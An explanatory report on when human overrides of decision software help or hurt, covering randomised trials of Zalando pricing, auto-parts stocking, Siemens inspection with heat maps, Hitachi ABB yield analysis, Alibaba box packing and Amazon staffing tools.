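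Software is trained on the same one-sided records. *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024) explains that Zalando never discounts its best-sellers heavily but gives slow sellers very large discounts. The forecasting model therefore has to use the sales of much less popular products to predict how a large discount would affect sales of a best-seller.

To estimate what would have happened without overrides, a company can let people propose them as usual and block a random selection. The blocked and unblocked cases are equally unusual on average, so comparing their results shows the average effect of the overrides. It can't show whether any single override was right.

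### Which parts to keep in each shop

Kesavan and Kushwaha studied the car-parts chain in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). A car has about 30,000 parts, and most of them don't fit any other model, so a shop can stock only a small fraction of what its customers might need. Customers rarely wait for a back order, because they need their cars. Yet demand for each part is so low that shops in this business sell through their stock only about once a year.

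According to George Mason University, where Kushwaha teaches, the chain built a tool that forecast demand for each part at each shop from local car registrations, the weather and the part's history. The tool flagged weak products for removal. Merchants, the buyers who decide what the shops stock, could reject a removal, and did so more than half the time.

The retailer estimated that holding a part for a year cost 25% of its purchase price. Suppose a part costs 40 and sells for 80. Keeping one in stock for a year costs 10, and selling it earns a margin of 40, so it is worth keeping if the chance of a sale is above 25%. A merchant who rejected a removal was in effect judging that the part was more likely to sell than the tool's forecast implied.

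The experiment lasted 12 months. For each part in the main analysis, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of the shops where the tool had flagged it, and followed the merchant in the other 85%. This let the researchers compare the same part across shops, instead of comparing parts as different as brake discs and wiper blades.

Overrides reduced profitability by an average of 5.77% for the products in the experiment, not for the chain as a whole. In several of the researchers' checks, this average loss was only borderline statistically significant. The difference between new and older products was much clearer. The merchants' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products in their growth stage, which were new to the market, but lowered it for mature and declining products. The overall effect was negative because the vast majority of car parts are mature or declining.

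A merchant might also keep a slow-selling part because customers who come in for it buy other things. The researchers repeated the analysis without products that might have this effect, and the pattern remained. But the only override merchants could make in this trial was refusing to drop a product, so the result is better evidence of their reluctance to drop products than of how overrides work in general.

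### Why missing sales history makes a merchant's knowledge worth more

During a new car's warranty period, dealerships do the repairs and buy parts directly from the manufacturers. An independent retailer therefore has no sales of its own to learn from, but many of those manufacturers also supply the retailer, so its merchants can ask them what the dealerships are ordering. Kesavan and Kushwaha's interviews showed that merchants and suppliers frequently have such conversations.

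A small calculation shows why this information loses value as a product ages. Suppose the software's forecast for a new part has a typical error (standard deviation) of 30 units, and an estimate based on a supplier's hint has a typical error of 15. If the errors are independent and neither source is biased, the most accurate combination gives the hint a weight of

30² / (30² + 15²) = 900 / 1,125 = 80%.

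After several years of sales, the software's typical error might be only 5 units. The hint should then get a weight of 5² / (5² + 15²), or 10%, because the software has become more accurate while the merchant knows only as much as before.

People seem to be bad at adjusting this weight. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to take a fixed average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, whether or not their private information is valuable. In an experiment with demand predictions for 20 products, this habit raised the error by 20% to 61%. A merchant in the example who always gave the hint a weight of 45% would have a typical error of about 18 units for the new part, when 13 was possible. For the old part, the error would be about 7 units, which is larger than the software's own error.

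In another experiment, telling people which inputs the algorithm used cut their prediction error by 25%, because they could more easily see what it had left out. In a third, encouraging people to depart from the algorithm's prediction only on the basis of their private information cut the error by 34%. These experiments were online, however, and a merchant's supplier contacts are harder to reproduce than a prediction task.

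### Zalando's first trial: blocking the least promising price cuts

At Zalando, unlike at Zara, the software's price takes effect unless somebody changes it. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested whether those changes helped. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando.

Each week, the software forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discount levels. An optimiser then chooses a discount between 0% and 70% to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who specialise in an area such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the chosen discount with a larger one but not a smaller one. They may notice a style going out of fashion before it shows in the data. They choose which products to change, but their discount must be the same in every country. Pricing managers then approve the changes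 in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking the overall discount level rather than individual prices.

During the study period, overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue, but only 7% of profit. These shares don't show whether the overrides were good or bad, because managers may have overridden prices on products that would have earned little profit anyway.

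To limit the commercial risk, the first trial included only overrides that looked likely to do badly. For each override, the researchers used Zalando's software to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. They ranked the overrides by the difference and kept the bottom half. This left 32,897 products in 12 countries, or 124,923 combinations of product and country. Zalando then blocked a random selection of the overrides for 15 days without telling the category managers.

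The researchers assigned each cluster of similar products to a single group. If they had assigned products individually, blocking a discount on one pair of boots might have sent customers to a similar pair that was still discounted, making that discount look more successful than it was.

Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 36%. Huelden and colleagues report 30% because they treat a log difference of 0.305 as a percentage change. Unit sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 178% to 295%.

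An invented example shows how profit can rise so much while sales collapse. Suppose a shirt costs Zalando 19.20, including delivery. At a price of 20, Zalando sells 100 shirts and makes a profit of 80. At 27, it sells 35 and makes 273, about 240% more, but has 65 more shirts left in the warehouse. If it later had to clear them at 10 each, it would lose 598 on them, far more than the extra 193 it had made. The fifteen-day trial was too short to show what happened to the unsold stock, so it may have overstated the benefit of blocking these discounts.

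The percentage is also hard to convert into an amount of money because Huelden and colleagues don't give profits in euros. One half of this sample was losing money on average when the discounts took effect, so a large percentage can reflect a small starting figure.

The uniform discount was probably one reason for the result. When Zalando blocked the overrides, prices varied more between countries because the software could set each country's price separately. A 40% discount might suit a country where a coat is selling badly but lose revenue in another where customers would have paid more.

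The trial showed that overrides predicted to do badly did do badly on average. It couldn't show the average effect of all overrides, because Zalando had left out the half predicted to do better.

### The second trial: blocking every override

The second trial covered the whole assortment, about 650,000 products in eight countries, for 13 days. Zalando randomly assigned products to groups before anyone knew which ones managers would want to change. It then blocked every override in one group, regardless of the override's predicted quality. For about 7% of the product-country combinations, managers proposed discounts and pricing managers approved them.

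This table gives the effects of blocking for products with an override. The confidence intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Huelden and colleagues report.

| Overrides blocked | Price | Items sold | Revenue | Profit | 95% interval for profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, bottom half only | +36% | −65% | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second trial, all | +15% | −39% | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
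| Second trial, bottom half | +15% | −27% | −21% | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Second trial, top half | +15% | −50% | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

Blocking every override clearly reduced revenue from these products, but its effect on profit could have been zero. Across the whole assortment, including products that no manager had changed, estimated profit fell by 3.6%, with an interval of about −9% to +2%. The second trial therefore doesn't support abolishing overrides, which a company that saw only the first trial might have done.

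The average combines good and bad overrides, whose effects differed greatly. When Zalando blocked overrides in the top half of the ranking, profit on those products fell by about a third. Blocking the bottom half may have raised profit a little. The gap between the two effects is 43 percentage points, and a rough calculation that treats the two halves as independent gives an interval of 14 to 72 points.

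The overrides in the bottom half of the second trial should resemble those in the first, yet the estimated gain from blocking them was 11%, compared with 237% in the first. Blocking also raised prices much less in the second trial, which suggests that the discounts in the first had been deeper. Both estimates were positive, but the 237% is a poor guide to what Zalando would gain by blocking such overrides all year.

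### Selective override rights

Zalando could do better than allowing or blocking every override by predicting which ones would help and letting only those take effect. This report calls this selective override rights. Huelden and colleagues recommend it, using the same predicted difference in margin that was used to rank the overrides in the trials. Zalando already calculates the forecasts it needs, so the rule would take little extra work to introduce.

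A manager's price can be better than the software's, even according to the software's own forecast, because the optimiser has to obey guardrails, such as a limit on how far a price can change in a week. These guardrails protect Zalando when a forecast is badly wrong, but managers can go beyond them. If a manager wants a much larger discount and the forecast also supports it, two partly independent judgements agree, so breaking the limit is less risky. Huelden and colleagues think this explains why the best overrides did so well.

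The rule's weakness is that it uses the forecast to judge the manager's overrides. If a category manager knows that a style is about to go out of fashion and the forecast doesn't reflect this, a good discount will be rated as a bad one. The car-parts trial suggests that this could be a serious problem for new products, where the software has the least data and people add the most. A company could reduce the risk by letting people override freely when there is little sales history, and by asking for a reason before blocking any other override. It should also block a small random share of the overrides it would normally allow, and allow a few it would normally block, so that it can keep checking whether the rule still works.

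Similar rules have been useful in other kinds of pricing. In a field experiment described in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, 2023), an aluminium retailer gave its salespeople prices from models trained on their own past decisions, which raised profit on the quotes by 11%. Simulated comparisons suggested that salespeople did better on unusual or complex quotes, so the researchers proposed a second model to decide whether a salesperson or the pricing model should set each price.

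People can also be a poor choice to make the final decision even when they know more than the algorithm. A right to override it helps little if using that right takes more effort than they are willing to make. Hotel managers in a study by Garcia and colleagues (2025) had valuable private information but changed their prices too rarely. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* in *Management Science* reports that letting the algorithm set prices would have improved the results substantially.

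### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

People can also use private information by entering it into the software before the optimiser runs. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) tested this in a field experiment at an auto-parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast for some products, and the software then calculated how to stock the shops. Profit was 4.92% higher than when the software ran without the merchants' changes.

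This contrasts with the 5.77% loss in the 2020 study, where merchants overrode the final decision. The new arrangement lets a merchant report that demand will be higher without having to work out what each shop should stock. But the two experiments covered different products and decisions, so they don't prove that changing the forecast is always better. A trial that randomly assigned merchants to one arrangement or the other would compare them directly.

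The researchers also worked out when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. If e is the software's error and a is the merchant's adjustment, the variance of the new error is

var(e + a) = var(e) + var(a) + 2 × cov(e, a).

The covariance, cov(e, a), is negative when merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. It must be below −½ × var(a) for the adjustments to reduce the variance, because every adjustment also adds some noise. Kesavan and colleagues found a var(a) of about 2,361 and a covariance of about −2,065, so the adjustments reduced the variance by about 1,770 (2,361 − 4,130). Merchants with some knowledge could still have made the forecasts worse if their adjustments had been noisier.

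Better accuracy and higher profit didn't always go together. For established products, the merchants barely changed average accuracy. They seem to have improved the forecasts for high-margin products and worsened them for low-margin ones by a similar amount, although both estimates are imprecise. An accuracy gain on a high-margin part is worth more than an equal loss on a low-margin one, so profit can rise while average accuracy stays the same. The merchants may have taken more care with high-margin products because more money was at stake.

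This offers a simple way to decide which products merchants may adjust. The researchers divided the 17,476 products into ten equal groups by the previous year's gross margin. Adjustments clearly raised profit in the top three groups, which accounted for 91% of the total margin, and clearly reduced it in two of the lower groups. The researchers estimate that allowing adjustments only in the top three groups would yield about 107% of the benefit of allowing them everywhere, and merchants could ignore 70% of the products. The extra 7% is probably too optimistic because the researchers picked the best groups from the same data they used to calculate the gain. Even without it, merchants would save a lot of work.

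Merchants also added more profit for new products and for products from large suppliers. That supports the earlier explanation about supplier contacts, although only 521 of the products were in their growth stage.

Zalando has made a similar change for its pricing managers. They used to give the optimiser financial targets for each country, which slowed the calculation and were sometimes impossible to meet. According to Gouttes, they now set one number per country that determines how the software weighs immediate revenue against long-term profit. A manager who hears about a competitor's aggressive campaign can change that number quickly, and the software works out the individual discounts. However, the number has no obvious everyday meaning, so managers need a chart showing the likely financial result of each setting.

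Flicker (2025) goes further by correcting managers' forecasts for bias and turning them into a full range of possible demand that software can use to calculate an order. In eight experiments summarised in the special issue's introduction, this method did better than managers' own orders and algorithms alone. It might suit the optimistic planners described in the section on demand forecasts.

Companies that block or convert overrides should also consider what the software learns from them. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of research by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang, explains that an override changes the sales data used for later recommendations. Early overrides can help by showing how customers respond to prices the algorithm wouldn't have tried, while later ones help mainly when they correct its mistakes. An override that loses a little money this week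 could therefore still be worthwhile if it improves later recommendations, but trials of 13 and 15 days would probably miss that benefit.

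## Factory quality: inspectors and engineers working with AI explanations

In factories, decision-intelligence tools advise on scheduling, maintenance, machine settings and quality. A scheduling tool proposes which machine should do each job and in what order. A maintenance tool estimates when a machine is likely to fail, so that a manager can repair it before then without stopping production too often. A tool for machine settings may suggest a range of temperatures or pressures. *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does this for injection moulding. A quality-control tool flags products that may be defective or looks for the cause of defects.

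*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews language-model agents for all of these decisions, but finds that industrial use is still at an early stage and often relies on fixed workflows. Two earlier studies of quality control, which used other kinds of AI, give better evidence of how people use the advice. In both studies, an inspector or engineer made the decision with the help of an explanation of the software's output, whereas some plants let software control equipment directly.

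### Heat maps for inspectors at Siemens

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. The 48 workers in the final sample averaged 13.8 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 printed circuit boards from pictures, and 28 of the boards had defects such as a missing or wrong component.

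An AI system gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was. They randomly chose some workers to also see a heat map that coloured the areas where the AI suspected a defect. Senoner and colleagues mention in an earlier version of the paper that both groups could also see a picture of a faultless board.

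The main measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of good boards approved + share of defective boards rejected)

A worker who approved everything would be right about 86% of the boards but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

| | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
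| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

The heat map raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) without slowing the workers. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

The AI's accuracy figures imply that it made only five mistakes, missing two defects and flagging three good boards. Workers who saw only the score corrected most of these mistakes, but they also rejected correct advice on about 13 other boards (195 × 6.5%). They made about 13 errors each, compared with five for the AI alone and about three for workers with the heat map. Without the heat map, then, workers erred mainly by rejecting good advice. Telling them how accurate the AI was might have been a simpler way to reduce these rejections, but the experiment didn't test that.

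Workers with the heat map did slightly better than the AI alone because they approved more of the good boards. They still missed about two defects each, the same number as the AI, though the AI had correctly flagged nearly all the defects they missed. Adding these workers to the AI would have done almost nothing to keep defective boards from reaching customers.

The figures for wrong advice also come from only five boards, so they could be quite different with another set of pictures. Defects were also more common in the experiment than in normal production. If only 1% of boards were defective and the AI's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 93 defective boards and 173 good ones out of 10,000. About a third of its warnings would be right, compared with nine in ten in the experiment, and workers might start to ignore them.

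### What the heat map contributed

When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online who had no relevant expertise, the heat map still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. The researchers had expected heat maps to help because experts can compare them with their own knowledge, but much of the benefit may come from showing people where to look.

A second experiment, in which 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays, was less encouraging. The heat map raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, compared with 82.2% for the AI alone. But radiologists with the heat map overruled only 50.8% of the wrong advice, while those without it overruled 57.7%. They did better overall because they also followed more of the correct advice, and most of the advice was correct. The difference in overruling again depends on about five AI mistakes, so it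 may be due to chance. Still, it suggests that a heat map can make people more willing to accept advice without helping them notice when it is wrong. A circuit board is probably easier to check, because the inspector can compare the coloured area with the picture of a faultless board.

A heat map can also be convincing without showing what the AI's output depended on. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) finds that most papers on factory inspection present maps that highlight "the right region" but don't test whether those pixels drive the prediction. An inspector can still use such a map to find a defect, but an engineer who wants to know why the AI keeps making a certain mistake needs a map that shows how the AI reached its result.

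### Tracing bad chips to a machine

Engineers at Hitachi ABB Power Grids, which makes semiconductors for uses such as power transmission, had a harder problem than the Siemens inspectors. The engineers already knew which chips were defective and wanted to know why. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes work with them on a transistor chip that goes through 200 processes. The data covered 1,197 batches, or about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 measurements for each batch. The researchers trained a model to predict each batch's yield, the share of its chips that passed the final test.

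They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each prediction among the measurements:

predicted yield = average prediction + contribution of measurement 1 + contribution of measurement 2 + …

Suppose a model predicts yield from two measurements, the choice of machine and the temperature, and its average prediction is 90%. For one batch, it predicts 86% from the machine alone, 88% from the temperature alone, and 80% from both. Adding the machine first lowers the prediction by 4 points (from 90 to 86), and adding it second lowers it by 8 (from 88 to 80). The machine's contribution is the average of the two, −6 points. The same calculation gives −4 for the temperature, and together they account for the full 10-point drop. This method can detect a machine that causes trouble only at certain temperatures, which a simple correlation may miss.

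The researchers ranked the 200 processes by averaging the size of each measurement's contribution over the batches, ignoring plus and minus signs, and adding up the averages within each process. A process ranked high if it seemed to explain a lot of the variation in yield. An implantation process, which adds impurities to the silicon, came first with 4.18, and an etching process came second with 2.30. The most important measurement in the etching process had a correlation of only 0.09 with yield, and a standard linear method found no effect there.

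The ranking showed the engineers which measurements to investigate, but they couldn't change those measurements directly. They suggested that the measurements might depend on which machine did the work, so Senoner and colleagues averaged the contributions for each machine and found large differences. One implantation machine had an average of +2.4, while the other two had −11.4 and −13.4.

Hitachi ABB then split 24 wafers from one new batch into four equal groups and sent them through different machines, keeping everything else the same. To protect the company's secrets, the researchers reported yields on a scale from 0 for the worst batch in the original data to 100 for the best:

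| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Scaled yield |
|---|---|---|
| Rated worst | Rated worst | 38.2 |
| Rated best | Rated worst | 50.6 |
| Rated worst | Rated best | 85.7 |
| Rated best | Rated best | 86.0 |

Changing the etching machine produced nearly all of the improvement, although the implantation process had ranked higher. The plant had used the bad implantation machines more often, so those machines accounted for more of the past variation. The ranking was therefore a poor guide to how much each change would help this batch.

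The study's headline result is that the two changes together reduced yield loss, the share of chips that fail, by 21.7%. At a starting yield of 90%, that would cut failures from 10% of chips to 7.8%. But the 21.7% compares the best group with the plant's historical average, not with the other groups in the experiment. On the scaled measure, that group was only 3.9 points above the average, while batches typically varied by about 12 points, so a slightly better or worse batch could have changed the 21.7% a lot. The comparison between the four groups is stronger evidence, because all of the wafers came from the same batch.

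Hitachi ABB later used the method on another chip, and the chip's yield loss fell by 51.3% after engineers changed two etching processes. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, and the company had chosen the chip because its yield was low, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. According to Hitachi ABB, its usual tools, which relied on correlations and expert knowledge, had not identified these processes. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes a similar case at another chip maker, where an engineer used a simplified model to decide which conditions to control more tightly. The number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

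### Why an attribution is not proof of cause

A Shapley value shows how much a measurement contributed to the model's prediction, not what would happen if an engineer changed something. Suppose a plant sends its most fragile wafers to its gentlest machine. Many of them break anyway, so the model predicts a low yield for that machine, and the Shapley values attribute the low prediction to the machine. An engineer who moved the wafers to a rougher machine would break even more of them. The model might have accounted for this if the plant had recorded which wafers were fragile.

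Senoner and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say engineers need to test proposed changes experimentally. The experts at Hitachi ABB also later found plausible physical causes. The bad implantation machines were prone to particles that ruined chips, and some etching machines had a loading mechanism that scratched the wafers.

The method also can't identify a cause that never varies. If an oven has always been too hot, the data don't show what would happen at a lower temperature. *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (2025) adds that Shapley values, the most widely used method of this kind in the semiconductor industry, ignore the order of the processes. If an early fault changes a later measurement, they may attribute part of the defect to the later process.

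### Beating the person and beating both

A company that introduces AI advice often compares the results with what its staff achieved before. This shows whether people do better with the AI than without it, which researchers call human augmentation. Human–AI synergy is a stricter standard, requiring the combination to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If people are 70% accurate, the AI is 90% accurate and the two together are 85% accurate, there is augmentation but no synergy, and the company would get more accurate decisions by using the AI alone.

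*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, it expressed each result as a difference in performance divided by its standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

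The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. In two tasks from the same researchers, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%, while in identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

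The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 when people chose from a set of options, as an inspector does, but gained 0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

The Siemens workers who saw only the score fit this pattern, because they did worse than the AI alone. Those who also saw the heat map did slightly better than the AI, although inspection is a decision task. But nobody inspected the boards without AI, so the experiment can't show whether either group did better than unaided workers. Unaided workers were unlikely to have scored above 96.3%, but the meta-analysis would have excluded the study because it didn't test them. The semiconductor study doesn't compare people, AI and the combination either, but it shows a useful division of labour, in which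 the software searched thousands of measurements and the engineers worked out what they could change. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain was small and could be due to chance.

### When explanations help

Explanations made no significant difference on average in the 2024 meta-analysis, so the large effect at Siemens is unusual. One possible reason is that people in most experiments never found out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback,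 they did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

Feedback may help people learn which explanations to trust. An inspector who rejects a board could find out from an electrical test whether it was faulty. But the positive figure comes from only 24 results, and none of the experiments varied only the feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways.

### Factory studies from 2025 and 2026

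The pattern has held for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Dividing up the work was associated with better results on both measures, and explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, but the main findings closely match those of 2024.

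These experiments cover many kinds of work, and the recent factory studies measure other things. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot arm with a camera that inspects kitchen-appliance panels on a working assembly line at the manufacturer Silverline. The time per check fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at the part 82% less often. This saves effort but gives them less chance to notice a defect the AI missed, which could encourage automation bias. Several operators felt less engaged and were wary of leaving quality decisions to the AI.

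Language-model assistants mostly help factory staff find information. *Yantra AI* (2025) reports that operators liked a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions about machines and energy use in 1.5 seconds on average. The assistant sometimes gave incomplete answers to questions that covered both subjects. The paper is a much weaker source than the Siemens experiment, and a quick answer doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

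*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studies a language model that adds written explanations to visual ones such as heat maps, and measures how well people feel they understand the explanations and how much they trust them. One explanation, for a circuit board, gives useful advice to check the highlighted area for a missing or misaligned component. It also includes the Siemens study's finding that heat maps raised inspectors' accuracy to 96.3%, which could make people trust the AI more even when it is wrong about the board in front of them.

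Researchers have barely tested whether people and language models make better factory decisions together than either does alone. Ren and colleagues consider general-purpose agents too unreliable for demanding industrial work and warn that unchecked errors could damage equipment or disrupt production.

### Recording the decision and its outcome

In a factory, the records that connect a decision with its outcome are often spread across several systems. *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (Chethan, 2026) describes a database that links a decision to the evidence for it, the resulting action and the outcome.

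In one example, an inspection finds that the surface of an aluminium wing rib is too rough. A sensor on the cutting machine recorded a jump in temperature at 09:44, and at 10:15 someone decided to rework the part. An engineer who reviews the decision later needs to know whether the temperature reading was already in the system at 10:15. The database therefore stores when each event happened and when the system recorded it. It also shows who authorised the rework and whether the part then passed inspection.

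Such a record wouldn't prove that the overheating caused the rough surface. Proving that would still take an experiment. Chethan, who works for Siemens' industrial software business, tested the database with simulated data from eleven types of system, so it hasn't yet been tried on a real factory's records, with their gaps and errors.

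## Warehouses at Alibaba and Amazon: adapting to people or enforcing the advice

When staff keep departing from software's instructions, a company can change the instructions or make the staff follow them. Alibaba, the Chinese online retail group, changed the instructions for its packers in 2018 and tested the change in a randomised trial. Amazon has been planning enforcement for the managers who decide where its warehouse employees work, according to internal documents that Business Insider described in July 2026.

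### The smallest box isn't always the quickest

In Alibaba's warehouses, software tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what sequence. For each order, it solves a version of the bin-packing problem, looking for the smallest available box that will hold all the items without overlap. Companies usually buy about eight sizes of box, according to *A Novel Bin Design Problem and High Performance Algorithm for E-commerce Logistics* (2018), and about 75% of the orders in its data had ten items or fewer. But even ten items can go into a box in 3,628,800 different sequences, and each rectangular item can face six ways.

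Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, point out that conventional algorithms are designed mainly to fill the box and tend not to account for how people pack. Filling a box completely wastes little cardboard but can be hard to do.

Suppose a customer orders four books that measure 20 by 30 cm and a small item that measures 10 by 10 cm, all equally thick. Together they cover 2,500 square centimetres (4 × 600 + 100), exactly the area of a box base of 50 by 50 cm. But they fit in that box only if the books go round the edge like the blades of a pinwheel, with the small item in the middle. If a packer starts by laying two books side by side in the same direction, the fourth won't fit. In a 60 by 50 cm box, the books fit in two rows of two, with a strip left over for the small item. That box is only 83% full (2,500 / 3,000), so an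 algorithm based only on volume will reject it.

In the two-dimensional packing tasks of *Towards Effective Human-AI Teams* (2019), participants tended to place larger objects first and to put them in the corners. They had stronger habits about sequence than about position. A packer with similar habits may find it awkward to follow a prescribed sequence that starts with the smallest item.

### Two reasons for taking another box

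Alibaba's packers departed from the instructions on 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box. Sun and colleagues distinguish two types of deviation. In an information deviation, the packer has information the software lacks and has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't or won't follow the instructions exactly. Miller (2020) explains in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* that this can happen when an order has many items or items with unusual shapes.

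Suppose the records list a winter coat as 5 cm thick when it is really 12 cm. A packer who chooses a larger box for it is using private information. With the four books, the records are correct and the small box would work, but the packer may not find the packing pattern. In both cases, the company's data show only that the packer used a larger box than the software recommended. Someone would have to ask the packer or measure the item to tell the cases apart. This is worth doing because a wrong thickness can also lead to bad decisions about shelf space and shipping, while the packer with the books only needs an instruction that is easier to follow.

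Packing took longer when packers deviated from the instructions, but they may still have been right to do so. A packer who finds that an item doesn't fit the recommended box probably has to fetch another and start again, so even a correct decision to deviate can take longer than following a correct instruction.

### An algorithm that expects the switch

Sun and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to identify orders that packers were likely to switch to a larger box. The revised algorithm prescribed a larger box for these "targeted packages" from the start.

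A simplified rule shows when this is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the packer will switch, d the cost of the delay that a switch causes, and m the extra cost of the larger box. If the packer would have switched anyway, the company pays for the larger box in either case, and prescribing it saves d. If the packer would have used the smaller box, the company wastes m. Prescribing the larger box therefore pays when

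p × d > (1 − p) × m.

If a delay costs 6 cents and the larger box costs 2 cents more, p has to be above 25% (2 / 8). The rule assumes that the packer accepts the larger box and packs it no faster than the smaller one.

This approach can work whatever the reason for the switch. If packers keep choosing a larger box for the winter coat, the model can learn to expect this even though nobody has corrected the coat's recorded thickness. It can't anticipate a one-off problem, such as a carton that arrived crushed, which is a good reason to let packers keep choosing their own boxes.

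### What the trial found

Alibaba ran the trial from 27 August to 9 September 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to the Kellogg School of Management's summary of the paper. It randomly assigned orders, rather than packers, to the revised or original algorithm. A packer could receive both kinds of instruction, so a few unusually fast packers were unlikely to distort the comparison.

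On targeted packages, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time with the revised algorithm, down from 29.5% with the original. Their average packing time fell by 4.5%. These switching rates come from the published article. The Kellogg summary gives 24.5% and 30.1%, perhaps from an earlier draft, but the drop is almost the same.

The revised algorithm prevented only about one in five of the switches (5.7 / 29.5). With the original algorithm, packers didn't take a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages, so the revised algorithm must have assigned many orders a larger box than they needed. The extra room may still have made those orders quicker to pack.

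The gain per package is small. If packing an order takes one minute and labour costs $6 an hour, a 4.5% reduction saves 2.7 seconds, worth about 0.45 cents. The change would lose money if it raised the average box cost for targeted packages by more than that. It also speeds up only the targeted packages, so if they took a tenth of all packing time, the total would fall by about 0.45%.

Estimates of the annual saving differ, even between two articles published in February 2020 by Washington University in St. Louis, where one of the researchers taught. Miller gives more than $2.6 million and says that spending on boxes may rise. *Zhang wins Olin Award for research on Alibaba packing time* (2020) gives more than $3 million and says the algorithm reduces material costs. Both figures are projections from before the paper's publication, and the measured reduction in packing time is much better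 evidence. Sun and colleagues include an employee of Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm, but random assignment left them less room to choose a favourable comparison.

### Amazon's staffing tools

IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the Business Insider report, describes three Amazon warehouse tools. DOPLERS calculates staffing plans, Full Facility Load Balancing recommends moving employees between areas, and Right Link Station automatically records when support staff check in.

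Full Facility Load Balancing updates its recommendations about every three minutes, using package volumes, forecasts and other operating data. Amazon's internal reviews found that employees lose a lot of time at stations that temporarily have no work, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska Amazons anställda behandlas som paket*, a Swedish article from June 2026. Amazon sees particular potential for the software where employees load packages into carts and containers. It can recommend moving some people from a quiet loading area to one with a queue.

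Amazon's documents projected that the tool could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). That is about $28 an hour, so the saving seems to be almost entirely labour costs. The hours equal the work of about 3,500 full-time employees, at 2,000 hours a year each. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, not real productivity.

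### What the managers objected to

Soon after Amazon first tested enforcing the recommendations, a warehouse manager asked colleagues to turn enforcement off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager agreed to turn it off temporarily. Other managers ignored recommendations, asked for the power to switch off the staffing controls themselves, or found other ways around the system.

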